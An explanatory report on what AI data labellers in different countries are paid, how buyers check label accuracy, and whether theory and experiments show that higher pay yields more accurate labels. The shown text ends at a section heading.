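# Pay on Task Marketplaces and the Accuracy of AI Data Labelling Across Countries

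## Who labels data for AI, what are they paid, and how is their accuracy checked?

Data labelling means attaching answers to raw material, such as photographs or text, so that developers can train or test an AI system. A person draws a box around each pedestrian in a street scene, decides whether two news stories report the same event, or picks the better of two chatbot replies. Developers train the system by adjusting it until its output matches these answers, called labels, or test it by counting how often the two match. Wrong labels therefore introduce errors into training and distort test results.

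Research papers refer to data labellers as annotators, raters, crowdworkers or data workers. Many find work on online marketplaces that reach dozens of countries. Pay differs widely between those countries, and between platforms within one country. Buyers therefore have to decide whether paying more would get them more accurate labels, and whether the answer is the same in Kenya as in the United States.

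### The work and how buyers obtain it

A buyer can divide image labelling into tasks that take only seconds. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had labellers relabel four standard photo collections in three steps. Some put a dot on every object of a given kind, such as bicycles. Others drew a tight box around each marked object, and at least eleven people then chose a name for what was in the box. On average, a labeller spent 1 to 4 seconds per image looking for one kind of object, 6 to 12 seconds on each box and about 2 seconds on each name.

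Text takes longer to label. *CROSSNEWS-UA* (Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser, 2025) used the marketplace Toloka to collect comparisons of news articles in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and English. For each pair, a labeller judged whether the actors, time, place and event were the same, and wrote a short justification. Each pair took 9.06 minutes on average. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) asked labellers which of two short stories was closer to a third. Chatbot developers similarly ask labellers which of two replies is better, and train the chatbot to give the kind of reply that labellers prefer.

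Some of the work now requires a professional background. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* lists openings from labelling companies in twelve categories, including coding, mathematics, transcription and red-teaming (trying to provoke an AI system into harmful or wrong behaviour).

Buyers get their labels by three main routes:

- **Open marketplaces**, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Toloka. A client posts a large batch of small tasks and workers choose which to do. The platform passes on the client's price per task less its own fee, as ICCR, a coalition of investors, describes it.
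- **Outsourcing firms**, which hire the labellers and sell the finished work. Sama, with headquarters in San Francisco and offices in Nairobi, has worked for Meta and OpenAI, according to Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.
- **Expert platforms**, such as Surge AI or Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier, which recruit people for what they know and usually quote an hourly rate. Their recruits include professionals who have lost their jobs, writers short of work and new holders of advanced degrees, as Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports.

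The routes overlap, because a large technology company may buy labels from a contractor that buys them from a platform. The buyer can then pay much more for a label than the labeller receives.

Most labellers on the marketplaces live in poorer countries and most buyers in richer ones (Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues, *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, 2025). Otherwise, it is hard to describe a typical labeller. The sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed workers from 30 countries and found that they were mostly between 18 and 30, with low pay for their level of education. In the Ukrainian news project, the median age was 49. In the United States, a study that Scale AI commissioned from Oxford Economics counted "flexible earning opportunities" for nearly 200,000 people in 2024. Of the labellers who answered its survey, 84% had at least a bachelor's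 degree, and 94% also had other work, studies or someone to care for (Scale AI, *Beyond the Algorithm*, 2025).

### From cents per item to dollars per hour

A piece rate is a fixed payment for each finished item. An hourly rate is a payment for time, though the buyer usually decides which time counts. Neither gives a labeller's real earnings, because searching for tasks, waiting for them, reading instructions and taking tests often bring in nothing. Effective hourly pay includes all of it:

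effective hourly pay = total payment ÷ (time on paid items + unpaid time)

In their Ukrainian news project, Dementieva and colleagues paid $0.26 for each pair of articles whose labels they accepted. At 9.06 minutes a pair, a labeller finishes about 6.6 pairs an hour and earns 6.6 × $0.26 = $1.72. Their target was Ukraine's minimum wage at the time, $1.12 an hour, so the pay looks generous.

When a labeller's answers failed quality control but the written comments were sound, the labeller received $0.15 instead of the full price. The project spent $129.95 on these payments, which corresponds to about 870 items, compared with roughly 1,250 accepted ones, so about two in five paid items earned the lower price. The median labeller submitted 52 pairs, which is 7.85 hours of work. With 31 pairs at the full price and 21 at the lower one, that person earned $11.21, or $1.43 an hour.

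The project also began with an unpaid training phase. If training and searching for the job took two hours in total, the same $11.21 covers 9.85 hours, and effective hourly pay falls to $1.14. That still barely meets the project's target, but the first hourly figure was about 50% higher.

Unpaid waiting lowers a labeller's effective hourly wage. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and their median paid week was 29 hours. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% received pay for that time. A labeller who earns the median wage for the median hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes $435 in 37 hours,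 or $11.76 an hour.

Average hourly pay also doesn't show how much less slower workers earn. *Fair compensation of crowdsourcing work* (Salminen, Kamel and colleagues, 2022) examined three projects whose buyers had estimated the time needed and paid everyone the same amount. Measured against the UK minimum wage, 76.5% of the workers received more than the intended hourly wage and 23.5% received less. These workers were answering surveys, not labelling data, but under any piece rate, someone who reads every item twice earns less per hour than someone who skims.

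### What labellers earned in 2025 and 2026

Figures on pay come from job advertisements, from surveys and reporters, and from individual labellers, and these sources measure different things. An advertised hourly rate applies only to the hours the company agrees to count. Each advertisement also appears once on a job board, whether it leads to ten hours of work or ten thousand, so specialist openings can dominate the averages.

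In the United States, advertised rates are much higher than the pay workers report. AITraining.jobs found a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026, for all countries together. For roles open to US residents, its *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 in mathematics and science. In law, medicine and finance, platform medians ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The union's survey, which found a median of $15, covered people such as the raters who judge Google's search results. In an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a US labeller at Outlier estimated the true rate at less than $5 an hour after counting unpaid training and meetings, and a colleague in Portugal estimated about $4. These are only two people's estimates, but they show how actual pay on an expert platform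 can fall below the advertised rate.

Kenya has few solid pay figures, which led the wage-research organisation WageIndicator to plan its own survey, according to its *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*. Koebler, reporting from Nairobi in March 2026, wrote that labellers there often earn "just a few dollars a day". The best-known hourly figure is older. A *Time* investigation, cited by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that Sama's Kenyan workers took home as little as $1.32 an hour for reading toxic text for OpenAI. Work can also stop for long stretches. A former content moderator in Nairobi described months "on the bench" without a stable income in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026). Moderation is related to labelling, and outsourcing firms often sell both.

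The founder of one labelling company told Eco-Business, in *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South*, that Indian outsourcing firms paid salaries of about $200 to $300 a month around 2024. For a 200-hour month, that is $1.00 to $1.50 an hour. The more recent Indian rates that are known exactly come from research projects and are several times higher.

The recruiter Second Talent puts a junior labeller's pay in the Philippines at 18,000 to 32,000 pesos a month in 2026. The lower end is close to the legal minimum, since a worker earning Metro Manila's minimum wage of 755 pesos a day would take 24 days to earn it. The range is weak evidence because it describes salaried posts and is meant to attract clients. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) says that labellers working for Scale AI in the Philippines have reported pay below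 the legal minimum. Scale AI says its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Both could be true if the company counts time on the task and the labellers count the whole day.

The *Dawn* article also quotes a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. We can't calculate an hourly wage from this without knowing how long each task takes.

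### Three rates from research papers

Academic buyers sometimes publish what they paid and why, but companies seldom do. The Ukrainian project aimed to pay the local minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. Penquitt and colleagues paid a provider in India €4.50 (about $5) an hour per labeller for 5,000 hours of work. They judged this rate competitive in India after comparing purchasing power (what a sum of money buys at local prices).

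Thennal D K and Hatzel paid labellers in India and Nigeria $1.30 for each set of three stories. They estimated that a set took four minutes, which works out to $19.50 an hour, well above the median wage in both countries. Their guidelines put each story at roughly 200 to 400 words, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about two and a half to five minutes to read a set, before deciding anything. If a set took six minutes, the rate was $13 an hour.

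So two groups of researchers who published in the same year chose pay rates in India that differ by a factor of about four. Their results cannot show which group got better labels, because one group's labellers drew boxes around cars, the other's compared plots, and neither group varied the pay.

### One rate for everyone, or a local one?

Salminen and colleagues describe four ways a buyer can set pay when recruiting in several countries. Under a flat rate, everyone receives the same amount per item. A time-adjusted rate gives more to those who take longer. A quality-adjusted rate gives more for better work, but the buyer must be able to measure quality, which may be impossible for matters of opinion. A rate adjusted to the cost of living depends on the labeller's location, so people in poorer countries have a reason to disguise theirs.

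All of these rules except the time-adjusted one are easy to find in practice, often in combination. Thennal D K and Hatzel paid one flat rate in two countries. Penquitt and colleagues adjusted their rate to Indian living costs. In a 2026 job advertisement open to residents of Kenya, India, the Philippines and many other countries, the software company HumanSignal promises pay in line with similar work "in your location". The Ukrainian project tied its piece rate to a local minimum wage and cut the payment for rejected answers, which is a rough adjustment for quality. Some buyers set a minimum instead. AFP (2025) reported that one company required labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour.

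Pay in dollars shows what a label costs the buyer, but comparing it with the local minimum wage gives a first idea of what the money means to the labeller. The table compares $5 an hour with several legal minimum wages. The Ukrainian figure comes from the news project, and Second Talent compiled the others in September 2026.

| Place | Legal minimum, dollars per hour | $5 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
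| Vietnam, lowest region | 0.68 | 7.4 |
| Vietnam, highest region | 0.98 | 5.1 |
| Ukraine | 1.12 | 4.5 |
| Metro Manila | 1.51 | 3.3 |
| South Africa | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| United States, federal | 7.25 | 0.7 |

Pay of $5 an hour is a good wage in some places and below the legal minimum for employees in others. The minimum wage is an imperfect basis for comparing pay because it is a political decision, can differ by almost half within one country, as in Vietnam, and often does not cover freelancers. Adjusting pay for purchasing power comes closer to measuring a standard of living. If the same basket of goods costs a third as much in one country as in the United States, $5 there buys what $15 buys an American. But this adjustment does not account for what a particular labeller could earn elsewhere in the same hour, which is very different for a software engineer in Bangalore and a farm worker in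 Bihar, even though they face similar national prices.

The argument for equal rates is that a correct box around a cyclist is worth the same to the buyer whoever draws it, so paying an Indian labeller less for it means paying less because of nationality. Williams and colleagues cite research on the freelance marketplace Upwork, where foreign contractors got less work than domestic ones and lower pay for the same kind of job. Equal rates also remove labellers' reason to fake their location.

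There are two arguments for paying labellers local rates. The same pay buys more in some countries than in others, and a rate that is modest in Ohio may be several times a professional salary elsewhere. Lower rates also buy more labels. Penquitt and colleagues spent about €22,500 on their 5,000 hours. At $19.50 an hour, the same money would have bought roughly a quarter of the work, reducing the eleven opinions on each object to about three. On a fixed budget, a buyer who cares about accuracy has to choose between paying people more and collecting more judgements.

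Labellers disagree about whether minimum wage rules should limit which tasks they can take. In *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work*, Mankar, Shah and Lease (2017) posted a task on Mechanical Turk, told everyone who opened it that they could not do it because it paid less than the minimum wage where they lived, and asked what they thought of the policy. Among those with an opinion, two-thirds of the Indians (31 of 46) approved and about two-thirds of the Americans (121 of 176) disapproved. The most common objection was that workers can decide for themselves what to accept.

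Self-interest may explain part of the split. Mankar and colleagues put the minimum wage at $0.28 an hour in India and $7.25 in the United States, so a real rule of this kind would have closed many tasks to Americans and few to Indians. One buyer opposed country-based pay because people on a worldwide platform "deserve to be treated equally". Of the 51 buyers who favoured paying the local minimum, 71% expected better work in return, but Mankar and colleagues did not test whether they would get it.

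### How buyers check the labels

Buyers cannot directly see how careful or skilled a labeller is, and they usually do not know the correct labels, which is why they pay for them. They rely instead on three kinds of check.

**Gold questions** are items whose answer the buyer already knows. The buyer mixes them in with the rest, and the share that a labeller gets right serves as an estimate of accuracy on everything else. The estimate is rough when the questions are few. Someone who answers 18 of 20 correctly scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, which covers both a careless labeller and an excellent one. More gold questions narrow the range, and each of them costs money without producing a new label. (How to attach payments to them is a problem for contract theory.)

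Gold questions also test mainly clear cases, because it is much harder for a buyer to write a reliable answer key for doubtful ones, where most of the errors are likely to be. Labellers who learn to spot the gold questions can take care only on those. If the key is wrong, careful labellers are marked down for correct answers.

An entry exam is similar to this method. Dementieva and colleagues had reviewers mark one by hand before admitting anyone to the main task; 43 people submitted work in the training phase and 29 went on to label. An exam tests whether a person can do the work at the start, but not whether they are still labelling accurately a hundred items later.

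**Agreement** checks don't require an answer key. The buyer gives the same item to several people and compares their answers, assuming that people working independently are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the same wrong one. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With eleven labellers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

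Labellers can agree by chance, so raw agreement rates need correcting. Thennal D K and Hatzel's labellers agreed on 86 of 100 sets of stories, but two people choosing at random would agree on about 50. The usual correction divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. When the labellers had to say which of two stories by different AI models was closer to a story by a human, they agreed on only 8 of 11 sets, and the corrected figure is 0.45. This question was harder and perhaps had no right answer, and nothing suggests that the labellers became careless on those sets. A buyer who looked only at the agreement rate could easily blame them for the lower agreement.

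Majority voting can also penalise a labeller who is right, so the Ukrainian project paid $0.15 for rejected work with sound comments and let labellers appeal. Labellers appealed fewer than 10% of rejections. Dementieva and colleagues take this as a sign that the control worked, but with only 26 cents at stake, an appeal may not have been worth the time.

The more serious weakness is that people make the same mistakes. Penquitt and colleagues showed each labeller a suggested name for the object in the box, and used a sample of objects without suggestions for comparison. For kitchen objects in one collection, the suggestion raised the share of votes for the suggested name by 16.8 percentage points, which a statistical correction reduced to 7.2. It had no such effect in a collection of street scenes. Eleven people can therefore agree because they all saw the same suggestion.

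Voting also could not recover objects that received no dot in the first step, because those objects never reached the eleven voters. Experts who searched samples of the finished work found that 3.8% to 11.6% of visible objects were missing, depending on the collection, compared with 11.1% to 41.5% in the original labels.

**Expert review** can catch such omissions, which is its main advantage, but it is slow and expensive, so experts usually see only a sample or the disputed cases. In the Ukrainian project, a language model screened the written justifications, and people stepped in when all three labellers disagreed or someone appealed. An error on which all three agreed would have passed. Penquitt and colleagues divided 600 images from each collection (500 from one of them) among three experts, who searched for missing objects, so only one expert checked each image.

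Experts may also apply a different rule from the one the labellers had. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling instructions for two of the four collections and wrote their own after studying the old labels. In one of those two, the street-scene collection KITTI, the number of objects rose by 60%, partly because they counted objects in regions that the original makers had told users to ignore. Leaving a car unmarked in such a region was correct by the old standard but is an error by the new one. Before a buyer blames a wrong label on the labeller's pay, skill or effort, it is worth asking what the instructions said and whether the labeller had time to follow them.

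## Why might higher pay make a labeller more careful, and why might it not?

Higher pay can attract different workers, or it can lead the same workers to take more care. Online workers often say they hurry when the pay is poor. Fowler, Jiao and Pitts (2022), in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, asked 1,369 people on Mechanical Turk how researchers could make academic surveys less frustrating. About 12% of the points they raised concerned low pay. One respondent explained that workers try to make each task, or "hit", add up to a decent hourly wage: "If the hit is underpaid, they will probably rush through". These respondents were answering surveys, not labelling data, and they have an interest in telling researchers that better pay brings better answers.

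Labellers for AI companies describe similar pressure, though much of it comes from time limits. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those thought the times were often too short for accurate work. One rater at the contractor Telus described being paid for only five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a former labeller describes the rate falling from $40 an hour to $25 for a set number of minutes and about $14 for some extra time. On many projects, the labeller had to carry on at the lower rate, prepare without pay or submit a poor answer.

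An hourly rate with a time limit on each task works like a piece rate. If Telus raised the rater's pay from $14 to $20 an hour, the rater would earn $1.67 for the video instead of $1.17, but still nothing for the sixth minute. Raters who complain about rushing may therefore be objecting to the time limit, which a buyer can extend without changing the hourly rate.

### Who takes the job

Weiss (1986), in *Job Queues and Layoffs in Labor Markets with Flexible Wages*, analyses labour markets in which more able people hold out for higher wages and employers cannot tell exactly how able each applicant is. An employer who offers higher pay therefore gets better applicants on average. Weiss gives the example of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, which planned in 1975 to lay off a tenth of its staff. The workers voted to take a 10% pay cut instead, but management refused because "the best workers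 would quit".

Something similar may happen on marketplaces. Turkopticon, a site where Mechanical Turk workers review buyers, says in its guidelines, *Fair payment*, that most established workers reject very low rates. Buyers who offer such rates depend on newcomers and on workers abroad who find the rate acceptable. But people also accept low pay because their alternatives are poor, whatever their ability. Refusing low pay may be a sign of skill among Americans with similar alternatives, but it is a much weaker sign across countries, because a graduate in Nairobi may gladly take a rate that an unskilled worker in Ohio refuses.

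Higher pay also attracts more applicants without screening out careless ones. Suppose that careful labellers in one country want at least $6 an hour and careless ones at least $2. Raising the rate from $4 to $7 brings in the careful labellers, but the careless ones stay, so a buyer who takes the first to arrive gets a mixture. Raising it again to $10 does not improve the mixture, because both groups already accept $7. Who gets the work can depend more on speed in claiming tasks than on skill. One Mechanical Turk worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people left their computers on and started work at 3 a.m. when well-paid jobs appeared.

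*Efficiency Wage Models of Unemployment* (Yellen, 1984) surveys reasons an employer might pay more than it takes to fill a job. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage because the employer expects to recover the cost through better work. One reason is selection, since higher pay may attract better workers. Yellen objects that this argument only works if employers cannot measure performance and then pay or dismiss people accordingly. A buyer with a good entry exam and plenty of gold questions, whose answers are already known, can find the accurate labellers directly, but the pay still has to be high enough for them to apply.

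Better-paid workers also quit less often, which Yellen lists as a separate reason for efficiency wages. This could matter for labelling when the instructions are long or keep changing. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions were revised three or four times in a row. Someone who has worked through all the revisions is probably more accurate than a newcomer.

### Pay for an accepted answer

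Once someone has taken the job, the simplest reason for care is that the buyer may reject careless work. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, assume that a worker on Mechanical Turk chooses the quality of work that maximises

expected gain = pay × believed chance of acceptance − cost of care

Higher pay gives labellers more reason to be careful if care improves their chance of having the work accepted. If payment is certain, a raise gives them no reason to try harder. Workers have to guess their chance of acceptance, because buyers often do not say how good the work must be. A rejected worker loses the pay for that task and also gets a lower approval rating, which buyers use to decide whom to admit.

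Ho and colleagues tested whether this uncertainty matters by asking 1,000 workers in the United States to find 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Among workers offered no bonus, those promised payment if they found just one mistake found 1.5 fewer on average than those without the promise. Fear of rejection may explain the difference, but the promise may also have suggested that the buyer expected little. Proofreading is also a task in which a careful second reading is almost certain to help.

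Whether a raise makes labellers slow down also depends on what else they could do with the time. Suppose a labeller can spend 2, 3 or 4 seconds on an image, and the buyer then accepts the answer with probability 50%, 80% or 90%, respectively. Rejected answers earn nothing.

If there is always another image waiting, a labeller earns most by getting the most images accepted per second. At 1 cent per accepted image, spending 2 seconds on each image earns $9.00 an hour, 3 seconds earns $9.60 and 4 seconds earns $8.10, so 3 seconds is best. At 5 cents, all three figures are five times as high, so 3 seconds is still best. A raise doesn't make slowing down worthwhile, because an extra second on this image is a second taken from the next one, and the raise increases the value of both in the same proportion.

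However, some labellers aim for a target wage rather than the most they can earn, like the Mechanical Turk respondent who mentioned a decent hourly wage. A higher rate gives them more time for each answer. If no work is rejected, someone content with $9 an hour can spend 4 seconds on a 1-cent image and 8 seconds on a 2-cent image.

The calculation also changes if the buyer has only a few hundred images. Finishing early then means doing something else, so the labeller maximises

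rate × chance of acceptance − outside option × time

A labeller who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere gives up about 0.33 cents for each second of labelling, and one who could earn $1.50 an hour gives up about 0.04 cents. The table shows the labeller's expected gain per image, in cents, after subtracting those lost earnings.

| Time per image | $12 outside option, 1 cent | $12 outside option, 2 cents | $12 outside option, 5 cents | $1.50 outside option, 1 cent |
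|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | −0.17 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 0.42 |
| 3 seconds | −0.20 | **0.60** | 3.00 | 0.68 |
| 4 seconds | −0.43 | 0.47 | **3.17** | **0.73** |

The labeller who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere refuses the job at 1 cent, spends 3 seconds on it at 2 cents and 4 seconds at 5 cents. The one who could earn $1.50 an hour spends 4 seconds even at 1 cent. The fourth second raises the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 cents when the job pays 1 cent. That is more than the $1.50 labeller could earn elsewhere in a second, but less than the $12 labeller could.

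A labeller working through a million street scenes is closer to the case of unlimited images, while the raters who spend hours each week waiting for tasks are closer to the case of limited images. In both cases labellers are paid for accepted work, and under majority voting, extra care can make a label less likely to be accepted when the majority is wrong.

### Fear of losing well-paid work

A buyer who rejects few answers can still drop labellers whose work turns out to be poor. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) sets out the classic theory of how pay then affects effort. In the model, employers detect shirking only some of the time and dismiss the workers they catch. A worker who can immediately find an equally good job loses nothing by being dismissed, so has no reason to work hard. If the job pays more than the worker could otherwise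 get, dismissal becomes a loss and the worker has a reason to put in effort.

A simplified version of their condition, applied to a labeller, is that care pays if

q(w − w₀)H ≥ c

- q is how much carelessness raises the chance of losing the work
- w is the hourly pay
- w₀ is the outside option, also per hour
- H is the number of future hours of work at stake
- c is what it costs the labeller to be careful, in dollars

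As another example, suppose q is 0.1, H is 100 hours and c is $12. The condition becomes 10 × (w − w₀) ≥ $12, so pay must exceed the outside option by at least $1.20 an hour. For a labeller who could earn $1.50 elsewhere, the threshold is $2.70, and a rise from $2 to $3 makes care worthwhile. For one who could earn $12 elsewhere, the threshold is $13.20, and the same rise has no effect because that labeller would not take the job at either rate.

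The required premium grows quickly if detection is poor or the work is short-lived. If q falls to 0.02, or H to 20 hours, it rises from $1.20 to $6. If rival buyers all raise their rates too, a labeller who can easily switch has a better outside option, and the premium disappears. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, unemployment then gives workers a reason not to shirk, because higher wages reduce the number of jobs and a dismissed worker has to wait for a new one.

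Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, describes evidence from a carmaker that paid the same wage at plants in different areas. Plants had fewer disciplinary dismissals where outside wages were lower, which made the job worth more to workers. Paying a single dollar rate across several countries creates a much larger difference of the same kind. But these plants may also have had fewer dismissals because they attracted better applicants, and dismissals are at best an indirect sign of how carefully people work.

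AI labelling only partly meets the theory's conditions. Most people who do this work can lose it from one day to the next, according to CTV News' *Gruelling low paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, and this insecurity keeps H small. The threat of losing work is real, since 31% of the workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed had experienced a suspension. But only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and one said that "people were randomly let go" whether they did a good or a bad job. Dismissals don't raise q if careful workers are as likely to be dismissed as careless ones.

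Higher pay can even make a labeller less careful. The Spinoff's writer had good quality scores, but a team leader warned that the company was unhappy with the writer's speed. If slow workers are more likely to be dropped than inaccurate ones, higher pay gives workers a stronger reason to hurry.

Instead of paying high wages, employers could in theory take a deposit and keep it if the worker shirks. Yellen objects that they would then be tempted to accuse honest workers of shirking. Unpaid balances on labelling platforms carry the same risk. AWU-CWA and TechEquity heard of a platform that suspended a worker's account holding close to $1,000 and restored it only two years later.

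### Where would a raise matter more?

The two examples differ on which labeller responds to higher pay. With a limited number of images, the labeller who could earn only $1.50 elsewhere is already as careful as possible at 1 cent, so only the one with the $12 alternative slows down when the rate goes up. In the job-loss example, the rise from $2 to $3 affects only the labeller with the $1.50 alternative. A buyer would expect raises to improve labels mainly in the United States based on the images example, but mainly in Kenya or India based on the job-loss example.

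Much of the disagreement comes from what the examples assume about the cost of care. In the images example, the cost is entirely the labeller's time, which is worth less money when their alternatives are poor. In the job-loss example, it is $12 for everyone, as it might be if careful work were tiring or unpleasant. If care instead took one extra hour, it would cost the labeller with the lower outside option only $1.50, the required premium would drop to 15 cents, and the starting wage of $2 would already be enough to make that labeller careful. So the effect of higher pay depends partly on whether careful labelling mostly takes more time or more concentration.

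If the buyer checks nothing, a labeller has no reason to be careful under either calculation. An image pays the same whether the labeller spends 2 seconds on it or 4, and with q at zero no wage satisfies the job-loss condition. Fowler and colleagues cite a warning that researchers who only occasionally use Mechanical Turk have little incentive to pay for quality monitoring, which inflates approval ratings. Labellers may still be careful out of pride in their work. Ho and colleagues allow for this by letting the cost of care be negative for some workers, but those workers would be careful at low pay too.

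### Returning a favour

Higher pay could improve unchecked work if labellers feel that they owe the buyer something in return. In Akerlof (1982), *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, effort depends on workers' shared idea of a fair day's work, and a firm can raise that standard by paying more than the market requires. The extra pay is a gift that workers return as effort above the minimum. The same dollar amount might be a larger gift where the usual pay is lower. Turkopticon notes that workers in India and the United States may have different ideas of what counts as an extremely low rate.

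This theory fits a workplace with colleagues and a known employer better than a marketplace where a labeller may know the buyer only by a username. *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market* reports that in lab experiments, a considerable share of people take the higher wage and do no more for it. Repeated dealings can change that, because even a selfish worker has a reason to appear fair if good work now brings generous pay later. A labeller who works for the same buyer every week may therefore respond to a raise that someone working for that buyer only once would ignore.

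DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, tested gifts in three experiments with one-time jobs. In the first, 446 people stuffed envelopes, and unexpectedly doubling their pay or giving them a wrapped thermos had no detectable effect on how many they finished. Gifts did make people more willing to do extra work. In an online experiment, 2,000 workers checked 40 mailing addresses for $1.60 and could then check up to 20 more. Without extra pay they checked 3.8 more on average, and an unexpected 40 cents raised this by 1.9. Offering 1 cent per additional address instead raised the average to 8.4 and cost only about 8 cents a worker. None of these experiments measured how accurately people worked.

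Ho and colleagues measured how accurately people judged whether two images were identical, a task closer to labelling. One group was offered $1.50 from the start, while another accepted the job for $0.50 and then learned it would get an extra dollar. The surprise made no significant difference, unlike in an experiment on the freelance marketplace oDesk. If gratitude had been important, the second group should have done better.

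### Getting used to the rate

Labellers may also stop seeing higher pay as generous, because people judge what their work is worth by what they are paid for it. Someone who gets 10 cents for a label may come to see 10 cents as the normal price and feel no more obliged to the buyer than someone who gets 5. The higher rate would then not make the labeller more careful.

Labellers can still notice a change from their old rate. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that the size of a reward had no effect by itself, but quality rose when the reward increased between two tasks and fell when it decreased. The labeller whose pay dropped from $40 to $25 may therefore have felt the lower rate as a loss, although it would have been a large raise for many others doing the same work.

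All of this assumes that labellers can get more answers right by trying harder. Ho and colleagues found that workers who spent longer on a task found 0.42 more spelling mistakes and made 0.17 more correct judgements about pairs of images per additional minute. These are correlations, and part of the reason may be that more conscientious people also took longer. When workers transcribed short recordings of heavily accented speech, those who spent longer were not significantly more accurate. Workers got about 75% of the words right, so there was plenty of room to improve, but listening again apparently did not help. Higher pay is likely to improve transcripts like these only if it attracts people who understand the accents.

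## Does a higher rate raise accuracy within one labour market?

Experiments can test these theories by offering different rates for the same task and comparing the results. Few of them used real data labelling. Most measured how well people sort photographs, fill in surveys, answer logic questions or type sentences, and the effect of higher pay varied between these tasks.

### More work, but no better

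Mason and Watts (2009) ran two early and influential experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, people put jumbled traffic-camera photographs back in order. The photographs were taken two seconds apart, so the order was hard to see when traffic was slow. Each person worked at one of three pay rates without knowing about the others. According to The Penn Gazette's report on a talk by Watts, there was a "very clear, linear relationship" between pay and the amount of work people agreed to do. Accuracy did not rise with pay. In the second, people looked for words in a jumble of letters, and higher pay again led them to do more work, but the quality was the same.

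*Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* treats the experiments as a comparison of pay rates, although the magazine describes the extra money as a bonus for accurate work. A higher rate for every finished set gives people a reason to finish more sets, whether or not they get them right. The result would be more surprising if the extra money had been a bonus for accuracy.

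Mason and Watts attribute the lack of improvement in accuracy to anchoring, or getting used to the rate, because people who were paid more also thought the work was worth more. Ipeirotis reported something similar, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). However, this doesn't show that anchoring kept accuracy from rising. Two photographs of slow traffic may look so alike that a longer look doesn't help, in which case even workers who felt generously paid would have done no better.

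The increase in quantity can be a problem for a buyer of labels. Watts said that people who were already doing a bad job handed in more mediocre work when the money was better. Suppose a careful labeller is right 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, and each labels 100 images. The dataset is then 75% accurate. If a raise leads the careless labeller to label 200 images while the careful one stays at 100, the dataset's accuracy falls to 70%, although neither person has become less accurate. A buyer can prevent this by limiting how many items each person may label.

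### Surveys and search results

Most later studies of pay on Mechanical Turk concern research participants. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reviews them and reports that most found no link between pay and data quality, while a smaller number found that higher pay improved it. Buhrmester and colleagues, for example, waited longer for participants when they offered less, but the data were about equally good.

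These results are weak evidence about labelling, because questions about someone's opinions or personality have no correct answer. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* makes a similar point and lists four studies, including the spelling experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which pay improved work that researchers could check. But being able to check the work can't be the whole explanation, since the correct order of the traffic photographs was also known.

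*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* puts more weight on whether extra time or effort improves the result. It does in proofreading, but may not in sorting near-identical photographs. The paper also cites a finding by Yin and Chen that very engaged and very unengaged workers hardly react to financial incentives, while those in between do better work when offered them. If so, an experiment's result depends partly on who takes part, and a raise could appear to have no effect in a group made up mostly of very engaged and very unengaged workers.

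Judging search results is a real labelling task in which a labeller reads a query and a document and decides whether the document is highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. Developers use these judgements to test search engines. Researchers usually measure quality by how often the labellers agree with experts. Samimi and Ravana (2014) review this work in *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation Experimentation* and report conflicting results. Kazai found that higher pay led to better judgements, whereas Potthast and colleagues found that it only affected how quickly labellers finished the work.

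A further study by Kazai and colleagues suggests that pay changed who did the work. Higher pay attracted more qualified workers, though sometimes dishonest ones too, while lower pay attracted more sloppy workers. Workers who were satisfied with their pay also judged more accurately, but this is weaker evidence that pay causes accuracy. People who find the task easy may get more answers right and also be happier with the rate because they earn more per hour.

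### $3 an hour against $9

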